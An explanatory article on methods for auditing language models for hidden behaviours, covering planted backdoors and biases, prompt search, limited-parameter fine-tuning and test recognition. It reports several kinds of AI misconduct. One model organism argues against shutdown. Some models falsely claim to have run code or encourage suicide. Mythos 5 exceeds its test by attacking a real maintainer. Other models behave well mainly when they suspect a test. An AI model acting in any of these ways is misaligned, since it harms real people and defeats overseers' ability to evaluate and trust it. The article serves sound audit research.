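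The planted behavior most like a local intron was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent rarely found it through chat, because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When a tool made the model write the user's messages, the model generated users who said they worked there, and the agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Microsoft's backdoor scanner also exploits models' tendency to leak what triggers a hidden behavior. A conditional behavior that developed without a concentrated set of examples might not leak in this way. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted behaviors may be easier to find than naturally occurring ones.

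Ten guesses per run is a generous standard. Using plain chat, the agent identified one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. At that rate, an auditor would need 47 independent runs for a 95% chance of at least one success, and would then have 470 guesses to sort through. All 56 models had a planted behavior, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report one in a clean model. Anthropic avoided this problem in a blind game by mixing two clean models with three trained to sabotage the company.

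Kane and colleagues cite *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, an August 2026 study by Richard Qi and others at Anthropic, as evidence that alignment audits can miss misaligned behavior.

### Searching through prompts

A tester can try an enormous number of prompts on a model and have another model grade the replies, instead of interviewing the model. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization Transluce, did this with six models with public weights. The team used two kinds of search. One generated and tested prompts in bulk, and the other used the model's internals to evolve prompts step by step towards a chosen behavior.

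They found over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior and published more than 175,000 conversations. When asked in English about an overcrowded lifeboat, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B encouraged suicide in reply to a user worried about the cost of their medical care. Nobody is known to have planted these behaviors, and each one appeared in response to a single message with no secret phrase. Some occurred in 1% of replies to the prompt and others in nearly all of them.

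Those rates apply to prompts that a search selected because they elicited the behavior, so they don't show how often ordinary users would see it. Anthropic gives a similar warning about its own targeted searches. The grader's instructions also need care, because a search will find any gap in them. For example, an early version of the self-harm grader counted advice to put ice on the skin as an instance of the behavior.

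A search that evolves prompts needs near misses to build on, and so do Jones and colleagues' forecasts. A backdoor with an exact trigger produces no near misses, so a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence against one.

### Fine-tuning a small part of the model

The method Kane and colleagues call limited-parameter fine-tuning tests for a suspected behavior without needing a prompt that elicits it. It builds on Donoway and colleagues' finding that bringing out an existing skill takes less training than teaching a new one. The auditor trains the model on blatant examples of the behavior but lets only a small, random fraction of the trainable parameters change. If the model learns the behavior more easily than a suitable control does, it probably had the behavior already.

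In most of the experiments, the trainable parameters belonged to an adapter, a small set of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. A judge model scores how strongly the replies show the behavior, and the result is

recovered elicitability = score after training a fraction *p* ÷ score after training all of the parameters.

If the score is 32 after training 5% of the parameters and 50 after training all of them, recovered elicitability is 32/50, or 0.64. If *p*, the percentage of parameters trained, is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, a model without the behavior learns it just as well as a model that has it.

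Kane and colleagues first built five model organisms from the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. Each had a fault that appeared only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its replies. One endorsed bad reasoning, one left out obvious dangers, one stopped partway through a task, one argued against being shut down, and one recommended tempting quick fixes. Five control models were trained with the same instructions but always gave good answers.

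Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish the model organisms from the controls. Five forced the model to begin its reply with chosen words, and five asked it to speak as a different character. Across 100 replies per attack from each model, the fault appeared about equally often in both groups. An auditor would have seen the difference if they had mentioned that nobody was checking.

Training 5% of the parameters on 450 examples separated all five model organisms from their controls. The gap was usually widest when training 3–10% of the parameters, although the model that left tasks unfinished needed 10–50%. When the experimenters trained every model organism on all five sets of examples, four of the five readily learned only their own fault. This second comparison did not use the controls, which a real auditor might not have.

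The method also worked on seven AuditBench models when the examples were related to the hidden behavior but didn't match it. For the model biased against AI regulation, the examples contained dismissals of safety checks and calls to release advanced AI quickly. Kane and colleagues had chosen these seven partly because they showed their behavior clearly, so the test was easier than one on randomly selected models would have been.

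The last experiments used behaviors that nobody had planted. Gemma3-27b-it tends to express distress after several rounds of conversation. Training 15–25% of the adapter brought this out about as strongly as training all of it, whereas two other models, from the Qwen and OLMo families, lagged behind. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the Transluce search had found prompts that made the model claim to have run code it had not run, but none that made it lash out or recommend hard drugs. At 5%, recovered elicitability was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviors.

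The Qwen result agrees with the search but may have another explanation. Safety training probably discourages angry outbursts and drug recommendations more strongly than false claims about code, which would make the first two harder to teach whether or not the model had a hidden tendency towards any of the three. Testing a second model without the habit of inventing results would help separate these explanations. The Gemma experiment had such controls, so its result is more convincing.

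An auditor also has to suspect a behavior before collecting examples of it, so the method won't reveal a kind of fault that nobody thought to look for. A positive result doesn't show which input triggers the behavior. Kane and colleagues didn't measure how often the method misses a hidden behavior or reports one that isn't there, and didn't compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

### Models that recognize tests

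All of these methods except neuron coverage look for a condition that the tests happened not to meet. It is harder to find a condition that no ordinary test can meet, such as "this is not a test". A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could pass any number of them.

An accident in July 2026 gave researchers a chance to study the problem. The UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. These actions caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model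 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. They added up to 16 facts to the model's notes, each indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four facts, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. With all 16, it still carried on with the attack in all 25 runs. When the notes also had a section with an instruction not to attack, it carried on with the attack in 3 of 25 runs. A test that used only direct questions would have given a reassuring result and missed what the model does in the middle of a long task.

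The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7–8%. The rate was 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried.

The newer Anthropic models look much safer than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment rather than better recognition of tests. Opus 5.5 had no failures in 300 runs, which by the 3/*N* rule would put an upper bound of about 1% on its failure rate, but only if it behaves the same way in real work as in the tests.

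GPT-5.5's clean record is also weak evidence, because when the model stopped short of an attack, its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task. It might have gone further if the attack had been easier.

A model that recognizes a simulation can also look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fake, so it might have been more careful on the real internet. But a model's claim that its surroundings are fake is poor evidence that it would behave well in real ones. In the original incident, Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated and went ahead with its attack.

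Anthropic tries to measure the effect of test recognition by examining a model's internal signals. These signals linked an awareness of being tested to a choice the model made in 32% of audit conversations for Opus 5 and 43% for the newer Mythos 5.2, according to company figures quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). As cheema points out, the figures don't show whether the awareness made the behavior better or worse, or by how much.

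More realistic tests are one remedy. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test runs that none of the models tested could reliably distinguish from real use, though the tests covered a limited range of scenarios. Developers can also add tests to close a gap in coverage after an incident reveals it. Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment as severe as that in its own cybersecurity incidents. It has since added a hacking challenge that the model can't solve without breaking the rules.

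### What a clean result is worth

| Method | Access needed | Prior knowledge needed | What a clean result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | The activity of every neuron | None | Every neuron fired at least once, though perhaps not in the combination that matters |
| Blind audit by an agent | Chat, plus raw text or weights for some tools | None | The agent did not guess the behavior, which also happened in 42% of AuditBench runs with the best tool |
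| Prompt search | Chat, plus weights for the guided version | A description precise enough for a grader | None of the prompts tried produced the behavior |
| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | Weights, or a suitable fine-tuning service | Examples of the suspected behavior and a control | The model learned the behavior no more easily than the control |
| Simulated tasks | The ability to run the model as an agent | A situation that might bring out the behavior | The model behaved well there, perhaps because it recognized a test |

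AuditBench's success rates allow a rough estimate of how much a clean audit should lower the suspected chance of a hidden behavior. Suppose an auditor initially puts that chance at 10% and the audit produces no false positives. If the audit finds 58% of hidden behaviors, as the agent did with its best tool, a clean result lowers the chance to 0.042/0.942, or about 4.5%. If it finds 22%, as on the hardest models, the chance falls only to about 8%. The same calculation for limited-parameter fine-tuning requires its miss rate, which nobody has measured.
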